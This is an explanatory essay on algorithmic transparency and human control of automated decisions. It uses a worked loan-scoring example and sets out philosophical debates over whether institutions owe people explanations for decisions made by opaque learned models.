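# Algorithmic transparency, human control of AI decisions, and the black box objection

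## What algorithmic transparency requires and what a black box is

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people who use, oversee or are subject to an automated decision should be able to see the factors behind it. An automated decision is one that a computer program makes or heavily shapes, such as whether a bank lends to someone or which applicants reach a job interview. Supporters usually defend the principle as necessary for human control, because it is hard to judge, correct or answer for a loan refusal when nobody can find out why the program made it.

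Transparency is difficult because developers now build many of these programs as learned models, which get their decision rules from training on data rather than from a person who wrote them down. Some learned models are so large that even their developers cannot follow how an input leads to an output. These are usually called black boxes. Some people conclude that no one should use black boxes for serious decisions, and others that the transparency principle is impossible to satisfy.

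Transparency has very wide support in AI ethics documents. The Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics in which transparency was the most repeated principle, and a Harvard study that found transparency and explainability in 94 percent of 36 prominent documents. The documents may not all mean the same thing by transparency. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a transparency principle with two aims: a general understanding of how AI systems work, and the ability of affected people to challenge the results. A company could meet the first aim by publishing a good general explanation of its system, without helping affected people challenge a result.

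### From credit scoring to a named principle

The idea of algorithmic transparency predates the phrase. It goes back to the 1970s, when automated scoring was spreading among American lenders and Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under these statutes and Regulation B, which implements the latter, a lender who turns down an applicant must give them a "statement of specific reasons". The legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2023) lists preventing discrimination among the rule's purposes. In practice, the applicant receives what lenders call an adverse action notice, which, as *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* explains, briefly states the main reasons in writing.

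This duty is narrow. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, quoted in the Federalist Society's *Opening the Black Box of Lending Compliance*, a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such explanations highlight a few features and withhold the rest. The duty doesn't stop the lender from keeping the model secret or limit how complicated the model can be.

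The phrase "algorithmic transparency" was in use by March 2015, although it is often credited to a 2016 study of automation in journalism. That study, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska's *Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media* (2016), defined it as disclosure about algorithms that enables "monitoring, checking, criticism, or intervention by interested parties", a wording adapted from an earlier definition of transparency in journalism. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had named algorithmic transparency among the research topics of a new office on 23 March 2015, according to Hunton's *FTC Forms Office of Technology Research and Investigation* (2015). By the end of that year Julie Brill, one of the agency's commissioners, had conceded that transparency towards the public was hard to achieve. She called on companies to search their own systems for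 unfair or discriminatory effects, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Algorithmic transparency* (2016) recounts.

The useful part of the 2016 definition is its purpose clause, which values disclosure for what it lets somebody do. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, generalise this idea. On their account, X is transparent to an audience A for a purpose P when the information about X that A can get and understand is sufficient for P. Transparency therefore differs from openness. An organisation that releases ten thousand pages of incoherent documents is open, but its readers may learn nothing from them, and a leak can make an organisation more transparent even if it was never open. Whether a system is transparent depends on the audience and the purpose, so both must be specified before the question can be answered.

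### What a lender can disclose, and to whom

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a printed card. The card gives 10 points for every $10,000 of income, takes off 15 for every missed payment and adds 2 for every year at the current address. The lender approves applicants who score at least 40. An applicant with an income of $40,000, one missed payment and five years at her address scores 40 − 15 + 10 = 35, so the lender refuses her.

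The card shows her that the missed payment took 15 points off her score and that she would have had 50 without it. Three more years at the same address would instead have brought her to 41. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she knows that correcting the record will reverse the decision. She can also challenge the card itself and ask why people who move for work should lose points for it.

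The lender could tell her all or only some of this. At least five kinds of disclosure are possible, and they serve different people: the decision-subject (the person the decision is about), the reviewer (here a loan officer with the authority to overrule the score), the auditor (an outsider who examines the system over many cases) and the public.

| What the lender discloses | In the loan example | Who mainly needs it, and why |
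|---|---|---|
| That a system is in use | A scorecard rated the application | The decision-subject and the public, who otherwise do not know that there is anything to ask about |
| Its purpose and data | The score estimates whether people repay, from income, missed payments and years at the address | The decision-subject, to spot a false record; the auditor, to look for skewed data |
| Its test results | Of 1,000 past borrowers above the cut-off, 60 failed to repay (an invented figure) | The auditor and the public, to compare the system with the alternatives |
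| Its general logic | The three point values and the cut-off of 40 | The auditor and the reviewer, to assess the rule itself |
| The reasons for one decision | The missed payment took off 15 points and the total fell 5 short | The decision-subject, to contest the refusal or to plan a new application; the reviewer, to decide whether to overrule it |

In practice, a disclosure can provide one of these without the others. The adverse action notice gives reasons for one decision without the general logic, so our applicant might learn that a missed payment counted against her but not learn about the 15 points. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Diakopoulos argues for disclosing test results without the general logic. Car makers publish crash-test results but keep their engineering private, and he thinks full source code would be "overkill" in many if not most cases. He proposes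 a law that would let members of the public submit their own test data to a government algorithm and get the outputs back. Someone could then submit two records identical except for race and compare the results without seeing the formula. But people sometimes want to know the weights. He also mentions a 1992 case in which a plaintiff forced the US Federal Highway Administration to reveal how it weighted the factors in its safety ratings of carriers.

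A workshop with about 50 people from the news media and academia produced Diakopoulos's own list of what might be disclosed: human involvement, data, the model, its inferences (including error rates) and whether an algorithm is used at all. The list overlaps heavily with the table but has no separate entry for the reasons behind a single decision. That omission is understandable for a news feed, but it would be a serious gap at a bank, which makes decisions about individual applicants.

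CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency* argues that regulators, researchers, journalists and the public need different kinds of access, and that many users could not interpret an algorithm even if a company gave them access to it. Disclosure also needs somebody willing and able to use it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) states in its full title that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience. For example, a lender changes very little by printing its point values in an annual report if no auditor, journalist or applicant reads it.

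### What can no longer be read off

Now suppose the lender replaces the card with a neural network trained on the records of past borrowers. The network takes 60 facts about each applicant, passes them through two layers of 200 units each, and produces one number, an estimated probability of repayment. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. The network has 60 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 = 52,200 weights, which is small by current standards. A training procedure, not a person, set these weights, making many small adjustments to bring the network's outputs closer to whether past borrowers repaid. The lender approves applicants who score at least 0.80. Our applicant scores 0.74, so the lender refuses her again.

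The lender can publish all 52,200 weights, and a patient person with a calculator could redo the sums and arrive at 0.74. But the applicant can no longer read off how much the missed payment lowered her estimate, because no single weight stands for it. Its effect runs through 200 units and then through another 200, and it depends on the other 59 facts about her; the same missed payment might lower her estimate by 0.10 and her neighbour's by 0.01. She cannot tell from the weights whether her years at the address helped or hurt, or what smallest change would raise her estimate to 0.80. An auditor worried about discrimination cannot see whether some combination of postcode and spending habits is acting as a proxy for race. The weights do not supply these explanations, but there are methods for producing them after the fact, such as altering an input and running the network again to see how the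 output changes.

Selbst describes the loss in terms of three layers: what the decisions are, how the system reaches them, and why it reaches them that way (the assumptions behind it, the choice of what to predict, its biases). The scorecard's point values are its "how", and anyone who knows them can predict each decision and see which questions to ask about the design, such as why addresses matter. People cannot reason about the "how" of an inscrutable model even when they have all of it in front of them, so they can neither predict its decisions nor tell what to ask about its design.

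"Inscrutable" has a fairly exact meaning in this literature. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) uses it for decision rules that are too complex, numerous and interdependent to follow, and *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) adopts that meaning. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable rules from nonintuitive ones. Suppose the old card also took off 5 points for applying after midnight, because people who did so had repaid less often. Anyone could read and apply that rule, but most people would still want to know what justified using it. A readable rule can lack a decent justification, and making a model readable does not supply one.

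Learned models tend to be harder to understand than programs that people write, but there are exceptions on both sides. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, draws roughly this distinction, arguing that there is no obstacle in principle to transparency where a human wrote the code, whereas developers of learned models can quickly lose their understanding of how the machine works. However, a lender could have derived the three point values on the scorecard by fitting them to past loans, which would make the card a learned model without making it harder to read. A program that people wrote by hand can also be too large for any one person to understand.

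### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot see or understand how it reaches its outputs. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that an automated system will often be opaque to the person it affects, and that a machine learning system will typically be opaque to experts as well. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and Hayes and colleagues adopt essentially the same division.

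One source of opacity is secrecy: the owner of a system hides how it works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. Walmsley gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely offenders are to reoffend and that judges in several US states have consulted in sentencing. The company behind it treats the calculation as commercially sensitive. Owners may also conceal that a system is in use at all. The remedy is disclosure, and the main dispute is over its drawbacks. Diakopoulos thinks fears of gaming are sometimes unfounded, since people cannot manipulate criteria they have no control over, and an applicant who "games" a credit score by paying her bills on time has done what the lender wanted. That reply works well for credit but is less reassuring for a tax office that uses a model to choose whom to audit.

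A second source is lack of technical knowledge. Most people cannot read code or statistical formulas, so publication alone would not help them. The remedies are education and intermediaries, such as a journalist or consumer group that can read the model on the applicant's behalf.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the complexity of learned models. Disclosure and training in statistics don't remove it, because even experts with full access can't understand the model. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic transparency?* says that social media algorithms often remain black boxes even to employees with access to them. A single system can be opaque for all three reasons, and a lender that says "the model is too complex to explain" may only mean that it would prefer not to show it.

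Philosophers of science have tried to define opacity more exactly, in slightly different ways. According to Hayes and colleagues, Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and *essentially* opaque if a being of that kind could never know them all. Claus Beisbart objects that what is relevant depends on what one is trying to find out. He calls a method opaque to the extent that an average scientist would find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The scorecard in a locked drawer is opaque to our applicant in Humphreys's sense, but it hardly seems so in Beisbart's, since any scientist who saw it would easily understand it. The network is opaque in both senses. Hayes and colleagues lean towards Beisbart's definition because it directs attention to the barriers to understanding,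 and so to what somebody might remove.

The phrase "black box" blurs these differences. Its popularity in this debate owes much to the law professor Frank Pasquale, whose book *The Black Box Society* (2015) uses it in two senses: a recording device, like the one in an aeroplane, and a system whose workings are hidden. Pasquale argues that people now live with both, because firms record them in detail and they cannot see what the firms do with the records. He compares this to a one-way mirror. His cases come from search engines, finance and the trade in personal reputations, and the problem in them is very often legally protected secrecy, though he discusses complexity too. When computer scientists call a neural network a black box, they usually mean that it is too complex to understand. Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A law that forced every lender to publish its model would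 end most of the secrecy Pasquale describes, but it would give our applicant 52,200 numbers without explaining the decision.

### The argument for transparency, and the objection

The case for transparency as a condition of human control can be put in four steps:

1. Humans should control serious decisions about people.
2. Controlling a decision requires being able to judge whether it is a good one.
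3. Judging a decision requires access to its grounds.
4. So the grounds of serious decisions must be accessible to the humans who control them.

The reasoning is valid if "judge" and "grounds" keep the same meaning throughout, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Few people attack the first premise. The second is meant to exclude weak control, such as that of an official who can switch the system off but does not know when to. Most of the dispute is about the third. We judge many things by their results, and an auditor with good test data might judge the lender's network without reading a single weight. The obvious reply is that test results are averages, from which the auditor can learn how often the network is wrong about people like our applicant, but not whether it is wrong about her. The strength of this reply depends on whether control has to extend to each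 case or only to the system as a whole, which the four steps do not settle.

The conclusion also leaves partly open who the algorithm should be transparent to. It covers the humans who control the decision, meaning the loan officer and perhaps a regulator. It does not yet cover the applicant, unless she too ought to have some control over decisions about her or has a claim to reasons on some other basis.

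The black box objection starts from the fact that some learned models have grounds that no human can read. This conflicts with step 4, and there are two readings of the conflict. On one, these models should not make serious decisions, because humans cannot control decisions whose grounds are inaccessible. On the other, the principle is too demanding. Useful models will often be unreadable, so nobody can meet a demand for access to their grounds, and perhaps nobody should have made it. Müller mentions an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that favors the second reading. They argue that human decision-makers may not always reach the level of explanation that people demand of machines, in which case the demand looks like a double standard.

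Walmsley offers a more moderate version of the second reading. He grants that "outward" transparency, about the relations between a system, its developers, its users and the media, may be easy enough to achieve, but thinks "functional" transparency, about the inner workings, often is not. In those cases he would settle for contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge an output even when nobody can explain how the system arrived at it. Hayes and colleagues hold that people cannot effectively challenge or correct an algorithm without sufficient knowledge of it. The two claims are compatible if "sufficient" knowledge can mean something less than knowledge of the inner workings, and the loan example suggests that it sometimes can. To contest the missed payment, our applicant needs to know that the network used that piece of data, but she does not need the weights. If her complaint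 is that the network gives too much weight to one missed payment, knowing what data it used will not help her much.

People take four positions in this dispute. One is that institutions owe people reasons for decisions about them, so a refusal without reasons wrongs the applicant even if it was correct. Another is that a human must make the final judgment, treating the machine's evaluation as advice to accept, change or reject. Some hold that only readable models should decide about people, so a lender who could use a scorecard should not use the network. Others reply that a system should be trusted if it has performed well in careful tests, even if no one can follow its calculations.

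## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

A bank that refuses someone a loan without giving reasons seems to wrong her, even if she would never have repaid it. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) builds on this thought to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions they cannot avoid. One of her main examples, taken from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), concerns teachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city was trying to improve its schools. It introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers developed by Mathematica Policy Research, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who had watched this happen to her colleagues, asked how anyone could justify evaluating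 people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

Her question would be fair even if every rating were accurate. If tests of IMPACT had shown that it usually identified weak teachers, a dismissed teacher still would not have known what she had done badly, whether the model had used the right pupils' records, or what to change in her next job.

### When an interest becomes a right

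Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a right as a limit on what individuals or institutions may do at their own discretion. Such limits burden decision-makers and sometimes other people too, so she sets three conditions that a proposed right has to meet:

1. It protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat.
2. It is necessary, meaning that it protects this interest better than the alternatives would.
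3. Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

A right can meet the last condition even if it is expensive to provide. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, Vredenburgh compares the right to an explanation with healthcare, which matters so much that only a very high cost would excuse a society from providing it.

She argues from an interest in "informed self-advocacy", a set of three abilities people need to look after themselves inside an institution. The first is representation, or having a say in the rules. Washington's teachers, for example, might have warned the city that a rating based on test scores would put those who took the hardest classes at a disadvantage. The second is agency, here meaning the ability to plan. Someone who knows the rules can spend months or years working to meet them. The third is accountability,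 which means getting mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. Planning depends partly on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years earning a qualification if an error that nobody will correct can make it worthless.

Vredenburgh illustrates the loss of all three with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which Josef K. is arrested, tried and executed without ever learning the charge. His fate seems arbitrary because he cannot obey rules he does not know, and inevitable because he cannot contest an accusation that nobody will state.

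People often make choices that affect us without owing us an explanation, as when a friend invites somebody else to dinner. Vredenburgh therefore restricts her argument to hierarchies that people cannot avoid. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and knowledge is divided among them. Those at the top do not fully know the interests of those below, who do not know all the rules. People cannot avoid a hierarchy if it has coercive power over them, or if it distributes goods so important that going without is not a real option. Our loan applicant is free not to borrow, but has little real choice in a society where people need credit to study or buy a home.

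Within such institutions, she argues, fairness and legitimacy depend on informed self-advocacy. It is widely accepted that a state may punish people only if they had the chance to obey the law, and a competition for jobs is unfair if only some of the candidates can find out the criteria. The institutions' power and complexity make informed self-advocacy important, but also threaten it. Learned models make the threat worse, though it already existed in the human bureaucracies Kafka wrote about.

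### What kind of explanation

Vredenburgh distinguishes three types of explanation. An intentional explanation gives the decision-maker's motives. A causal explanation gives what brought the outcome about, which may have nothing to do with anyone's reasons. A normative explanation gives the considerations that count in favour of the decision. Suppose a school dismisses a teacher because her pupils' test scores fell and pulled her rating below a cut-off. The head may have dismissed her to avoid trouble with the city, which would be the intentional explanation. The fall in scores is the causal explanation. A normative explanation would have to show that falling scores, measured in this way, are a good reason to dismiss a teacher. The intentional and causal explanations could both be true even if there is no good normative explanation.

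Vredenburgh argues that people have a claim to "rule-based" normative and causal explanations, which refer to the rules the institution applies. A person needs to know what a rule is and the main reasons for it in order to influence it or argue that somebody misapplied it. Her example is the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, which in 2017 asked the public to comment on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had only asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider. US agencies therefore publish proposed rules together with the need and reasons for them.

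To plan, people need causal explanations. Vredenburgh wants the bank to give the relevant rules and reliable generalisations about what causes people to repay loans, rather than describe what happened inside its model when it scored our applicant. Her proposal is therefore distinct from counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have had to differ for the model's output to change. It should also reduce gaming, because borrowers would learn what makes people repay, not just which proxies raise their scores.

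For the lender's neural network, the proposal requires less explanation than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. The bank would tell our applicant that it lends to people whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 0.80, and that it bases this estimate partly on missed payments because people who have missed payments repay less often. She could then check her record and plan for next year. The bank would not tell her how much the missed payment contributed to her 0.74, because that effect differs from one applicant to the next. Vredenburgh allows more personal explanations where more is at stake, and she thinks credit may be such a case in a society with large differences in income.

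### Would something cheaper do?

One objection to the necessity condition is that people can defend themselves with evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to get than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them, although he was qualified. Each application had involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before. No employer had explained its decision to him, but his friend's second-hand information was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

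Vredenburgh answers that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father. A layperson often cannot tell that the use of some fact about her is objectionable. Some employers, for instance, treat applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, though it is doubtful that they are a good one. A rejected applicant who learns that her credit score counted against her has evidence, but she does not know which assumption to challenge unless someone tells her what the employer took the score to show.

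This is a good reply to the suggestion that evidence alone is enough. It is less effective against the suggestion that people need evidence and a free lawyer, since Behm's father managed without an explanation. Vredenburgh also wants people to have free experts, although her reason concerns cost.

Cost is a difficulty because an explanation has to be both true and intelligible. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone who cannot afford an expert. Tailoring the explanation to each applicant's needs and abilities would be very expensive for the bank. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a high-level description of the rules and give people free experts to help them use it. She draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel's notion of functional transparency, which means knowing the general rules by which inputs lead to outputs, but not necessarily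 how the code carries them out or how the program ran on one person's data. For a neural network, developers can build a simpler model that imitates it and give the simpler model's rules.

The free experts would resemble caseworkers in a welfare office. When Indiana automated welfare eligibility decisions, claimants received "failure to cooperate" notices. State senator Vi Simpson complained that people used to be able to call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. An expert who sees many claimants can also notice patterns of error that no single claimant could detect.

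Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is more suspicious of experts. She argues that when governments disclose technical details that neither officials nor the public can interpret, power goes to the people who interpret them, who often work for the companies that built the system. Vredenburgh's caseworkers avoid this problem only if they are independent of the institution and its suppliers, so a bank that offers its customers one of its own analysts has not provided what Vredenburgh has in mind.

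Vredenburgh also gives a case in which a high-level description was enough. The Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It assumed that a person had earned her annual income evenly across every fortnight. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claimed benefits in the other 13, when she earned nothing. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed and receives a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without any record of how the system had handled their own files.

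However, anyone who heard the Robodebt rule could understand it. With a neural network, the high-level rules are only an approximation, and they may leave out what went wrong in one person's case. Vredenburgh accepts that this will sometimes happen. If the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, she thinks the right forbids an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to comply. If the institution is distributing benefits, she thinks more abstract explanations may be enough, as long as everyone is about equally able to use them. Losing a job is a serious harm, so on this test Washington probably should not have used IMPACT until it could explain the ratings, although Vredenburgh does not settle how far the right applies to employment.

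### A duty to the whole political community

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the person affected by a decision. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that institutions also owe explanations to the political community, and that this is their primary duty. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. AI lets fewer people have more power. Once, a person could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company behind COMPAS, the risk-scoring program, could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

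Lazar holds that power is permissible only if it is used for good ends, used legitimately and held with authority. Legitimate use means staying within limits, following rules that people know in advance, treating like cases alike and answering to those who can challenge or replace the people in power. Authority is the right to use the power at all, which he thinks comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it. He also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether these standards are met.

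Lazar argues for publicity partly by pointing out that people cannot hold officials to a rule unless they can tell whether the officials follow it. He also compares authorisation to consent. Consent has doubtful force if the person giving it does not know what she is agreeing to, and the same seems true of authorising someone to use power in secret. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer system to pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up some rubbish but cannot show that the town appointed him. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable authority over you.

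Lazar also makes the stronger claim that people who cannot tell whether those in power are treating them as equals are not being treated as equals. That doesn't seem to follow. A voter who cannot check the count may still have had her vote counted properly, even though she has no assurance that it was. But Lazar's conclusion doesn't need this claim, because the point about accountability is enough to show that power nobody can check is defective.

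It follows that governments must be able to explain their computational tools, but much of what Lazar asks for does not require anyone to read a network's weights. He wants to know:

- which rules a system applies, and whether anyone changed them to suit the software;
- which data it uses, and whether that data is appropriate evidence;
- whether it treats people who differ only in race, say, in the same way;
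- whether a tiny change in the input, or an arbitrary choice between equally accurate models, would have reversed the result;
- which people made the system work as it does, and who authorised them.

A government could answer most of these questions about a black box by keeping good records and testing it. According to Lazar, an explanation of Robodebt revealed that it applied an averaging rule that had been deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s. Some of his other demands are harder to meet. He wants officials to make the right decisions for the right reasons, so he thinks developers should, where possible, build models that let people see how much each feature contributed to the result.

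Lazar's duty differs from Vredenburgh's in practice. It requires only that an explanation be available if the community calls for it, not that every decision be explained, and an explanation of the whole system will often do. It also allows some secrecy. If businesses would game a search engine whose workings they knew, or an enemy would benefit from knowing how an army uses AI, the explanation can go to the public's representatives in a secure setting. The two duties differ on correct decisions too. Lazar thinks that when officials illegitimately reach a decision that is justified on its merits, the person it affects may often have no valid complaint, but the rest of the community clearly does.

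This makes his argument less useful to our applicant. Lazar distinguishes companies that govern on the community's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, from companies that merely have its permission to operate. He thinks the standards for public bodies apply to the first kind with much the same force. A commercial bank looks more like the second kind, and he says standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to such companies at all. Vredenburgh's argument applies to the bank more easily because it depends on how much people need credit, whoever provides it.

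Pamuk develops the political side of the argument. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups and cancelling the visas of those flagged. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show students the evidence against them or explain how it was using the software. With a list of the phrases that triggered the system, students would have known what to avoid posting, but the list would not have justified the policy. Pamuk wants officials to defend the choices people made: why the system exists, what it optimises, how well it does so, and who gains and loses by it. Citizens can debate those questions without understanding the model.

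### Rule by algorithm, and duties that can give way

The philosopher John Danaher raised a similar worry in "The threat of algocracy" (2016), where "algocracy" means a system of government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and constrain how people interact with it. Chomanski (2022) reconstructs an argument that Danaher considers, roughly as follows:

1. Algocracy involves algorithms.
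2. Algorithms are opaque.
3. Opacity prevents people from understanding decisions and taking an informed part in them.
4. Government decisions are not legitimate without such understanding and participation.
5. So opacity undermines legitimacy.
6. So algocracy undermines legitimacy.

Chomanski thinks the fourth premise is the only one open to challenge, and he notes that Danaher does not seem to fully endorse the argument. He would replace the premise with a weaker one, that a lack of understanding and participation is a *prima facie* reason to think a decision less legitimate. A government could then still use an opaque system, but it would have to justify doing so. The second premise is also questionable, since a printed scorecard is an algorithm that anyone can read. The argument works best against particular opaque systems, and it doesn't show that government by algorithm is wrong as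 such.

Chomanski also argues that it is not enough for a system to be understandable in principle. He imagines a city that must consult the public before changing its laws, and holds the meeting in a place that people can reach only by helicopter. Everyone is free to attend, but it would be absurd to call this a public consultation. Publishing an algorithm that takes years of training to understand is similar, especially if the people it affects are poor. Most voters also have little reason to learn how the system works, because one vote is unlikely to change anything and they may never expect to encounter the system. Lazar's reasonably competent citizen could in theory check how a child protection agency scores families, but this does little for the families if no such citizen ever does. Vredenburgh's free experts are one way to reduce the burden of understanding these systems.

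If opacity is only a reason against a decision, transparency should be a duty that can give way to others. Hayes (2020) defends this view in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, using the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of *prima facie* duties. We should fulfil a *prima facie* duty unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. For example, someone may break a promise to meet a friend in order to help at an accident. Hayes derives transparency from more basic duties, including beneficence and justice, and grounds it in the value of knowledge. He calls it "overridable but ineradicable", meaning that good enough reasons can justify secrecy but the duty still counts.

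Hayes's examples come from policing. Chicago's police used an algorithm that gave people a score of up to 500 for their risk of involvement in gun violence, as victim or perpetrator. Publishing every detail of such a system might help some people evade it. Even if that justifies hiding the exact formula from the public, the police might still owe the public an account of what data they use, and owe a court or inspector the formula itself. Since transparency comes in degrees, the police have to justify each restriction separately.

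### Whether the right survives its critics

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that governments must justify their power in terms citizens can accept), and a right to a high-level explanation of a whole system. In their view, each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but call these cases "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right.

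The objection that explanations are second-best has some force. If a model treats one racial group unfairly, an audit of thousands of decisions is more likely to reveal it than thousands of individual explanations. A refused applicant might also prefer a new decision by somebody competent to a precise explanation of why she was refused. Vredenburgh concedes much of this. She says an explanation is no use without an appeals process, and she praises US discrimination law for using statistical patterns in hiring to decide when an employer must justify its methods.

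The point about rarity is less convincing. A person who is refused usually cannot know whether hers is one of the rare cases in which only an explanation would expose a mistake. If institutions had to explain only unjustified decisions, someone would first have to identify them. We give defendants a right to a lawyer without assuming that most of them would otherwise be wrongly convicted. But this defence works only where mistakes are serious enough to justify explaining many correct decisions too, which supports Vredenburgh's restriction to high stakes.

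Elanor Taylor objects in *Explanation and the right to explanation* that automated systems may have no explanation of the right kind to give. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, she writes that asking for an explanation that articulates reasons treats the source of a decision as "a rational being". A machine is not one, so she thinks asking it for reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on her. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

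Taylor may well be right about machines, but people at the bank chose to use the network, chose repayment as the thing to predict and set the cut-off at 0.80, and our applicant can ask them for their reasons. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) offers a different reply, which applies to the outputs themselves. It distinguishes motivating reasons, which actually move an agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An explanation needs motivating reasons, and the paper agrees that models cannot supply them. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give for an output however the model produced it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further, arguing that justifiable algorithms are more useful than transparent ones for planning and for challenging decisions.

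Justification alone is not enough, because a good reason for a decision may have played no part in it. Suppose the network marked our applicant down because of her postcode, and the bank then points out that her missed payment was a good enough reason to refuse her. That might justify the refusal, but it would hide the use of postcodes from her and from any regulator. Lazar argues more generally that a justification concerns whether a decision was permissible, not how anyone reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. Taylor's objection therefore succeeds against the idea that a model owes people its reasons, but the institution still has a duty to say which rules and data it used, and why.

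Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, criticize Vredenburgh's argument more directly. They say that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). In some decisions, the criteria are not fixed beforehand and must be discovered along the way. Cordasco and Véliz argue that making explanations of these decisions reliable and verifiable makes the decisions less accurate, whether a human or an AI system makes them. An editor looking for original novels is a plausible example. She could follow a checklist and explain every rejection by it, but she would probably miss books that are good in ways nobody had thought to list. Since a general demand for full explanations would make such decisions worse, Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support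 a general right to them. Where institutions do owe full explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

This is the strongest of the objections, because it uses Vredenburgh's own condition about cost. But it applies more in some areas than in others. In welfare, the criteria usually come from legislation, and an official who applies newly discovered ones is breaking the law. Lending is somewhere in between, because the bank knows it wants to predict repayment but trains a network to find out what predicts it. Vredenburgh could reply that her high-level descriptions are less demanding than the full explanations Cordasco and Véliz have in mind, and so should reduce accuracy less. But a less detailed description may also be less reliable and harder to check, and Cordasco and Véliz say self-advocacy requires explanations people can rely on and check.

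Their alternative grounds also overlap with Vredenburgh's. She values self-advocacy largely because institutions need it to be fair and legitimate, so basing the duty on fairness instead changes her argument less than it might seem. Trust is a more independent ground, and Kim and Routledge had already based a right to explanation on it in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. They criticize the assumption that informed consent is a single completed transaction, because companies keep finding new uses for people's data.

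Another objection is that automated decisions are not special. Karlan and Kugelberg complain that supporters of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and natural science policy. A related complaint is that people hold machines to a standard that human officials could not meet. Vredenburgh can agree that automated decisions are not special, because her argument applies to any hierarchy that people cannot avoid, and the case of Josef K. involves no computer. On her theory, it is also wrong for a human clerk to refuse someone a benefit without explanation. Automation mainly changes the scale of the problem, because one hidden error in a widely used model can affect people in many places at once.

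### The duty that remains

These objections greatly weaken the claim that everyone has a right to a complete account of how a system reached its output. Such an account may not exist in a usable form, and other safeguards often protect people better. But institutions that people cannot realistically avoid still have a narrower duty to tell them that a system is in use, what rules and data it uses, and why these are appropriate for the decision. The explanation should be one that an ordinary person can use with free help. If a decision harms someone or denies her something she is entitled to, she also needs enough information about her own case to find a mistake and appeal. An institution that cannot give her this information needs a very good reason to use the system.

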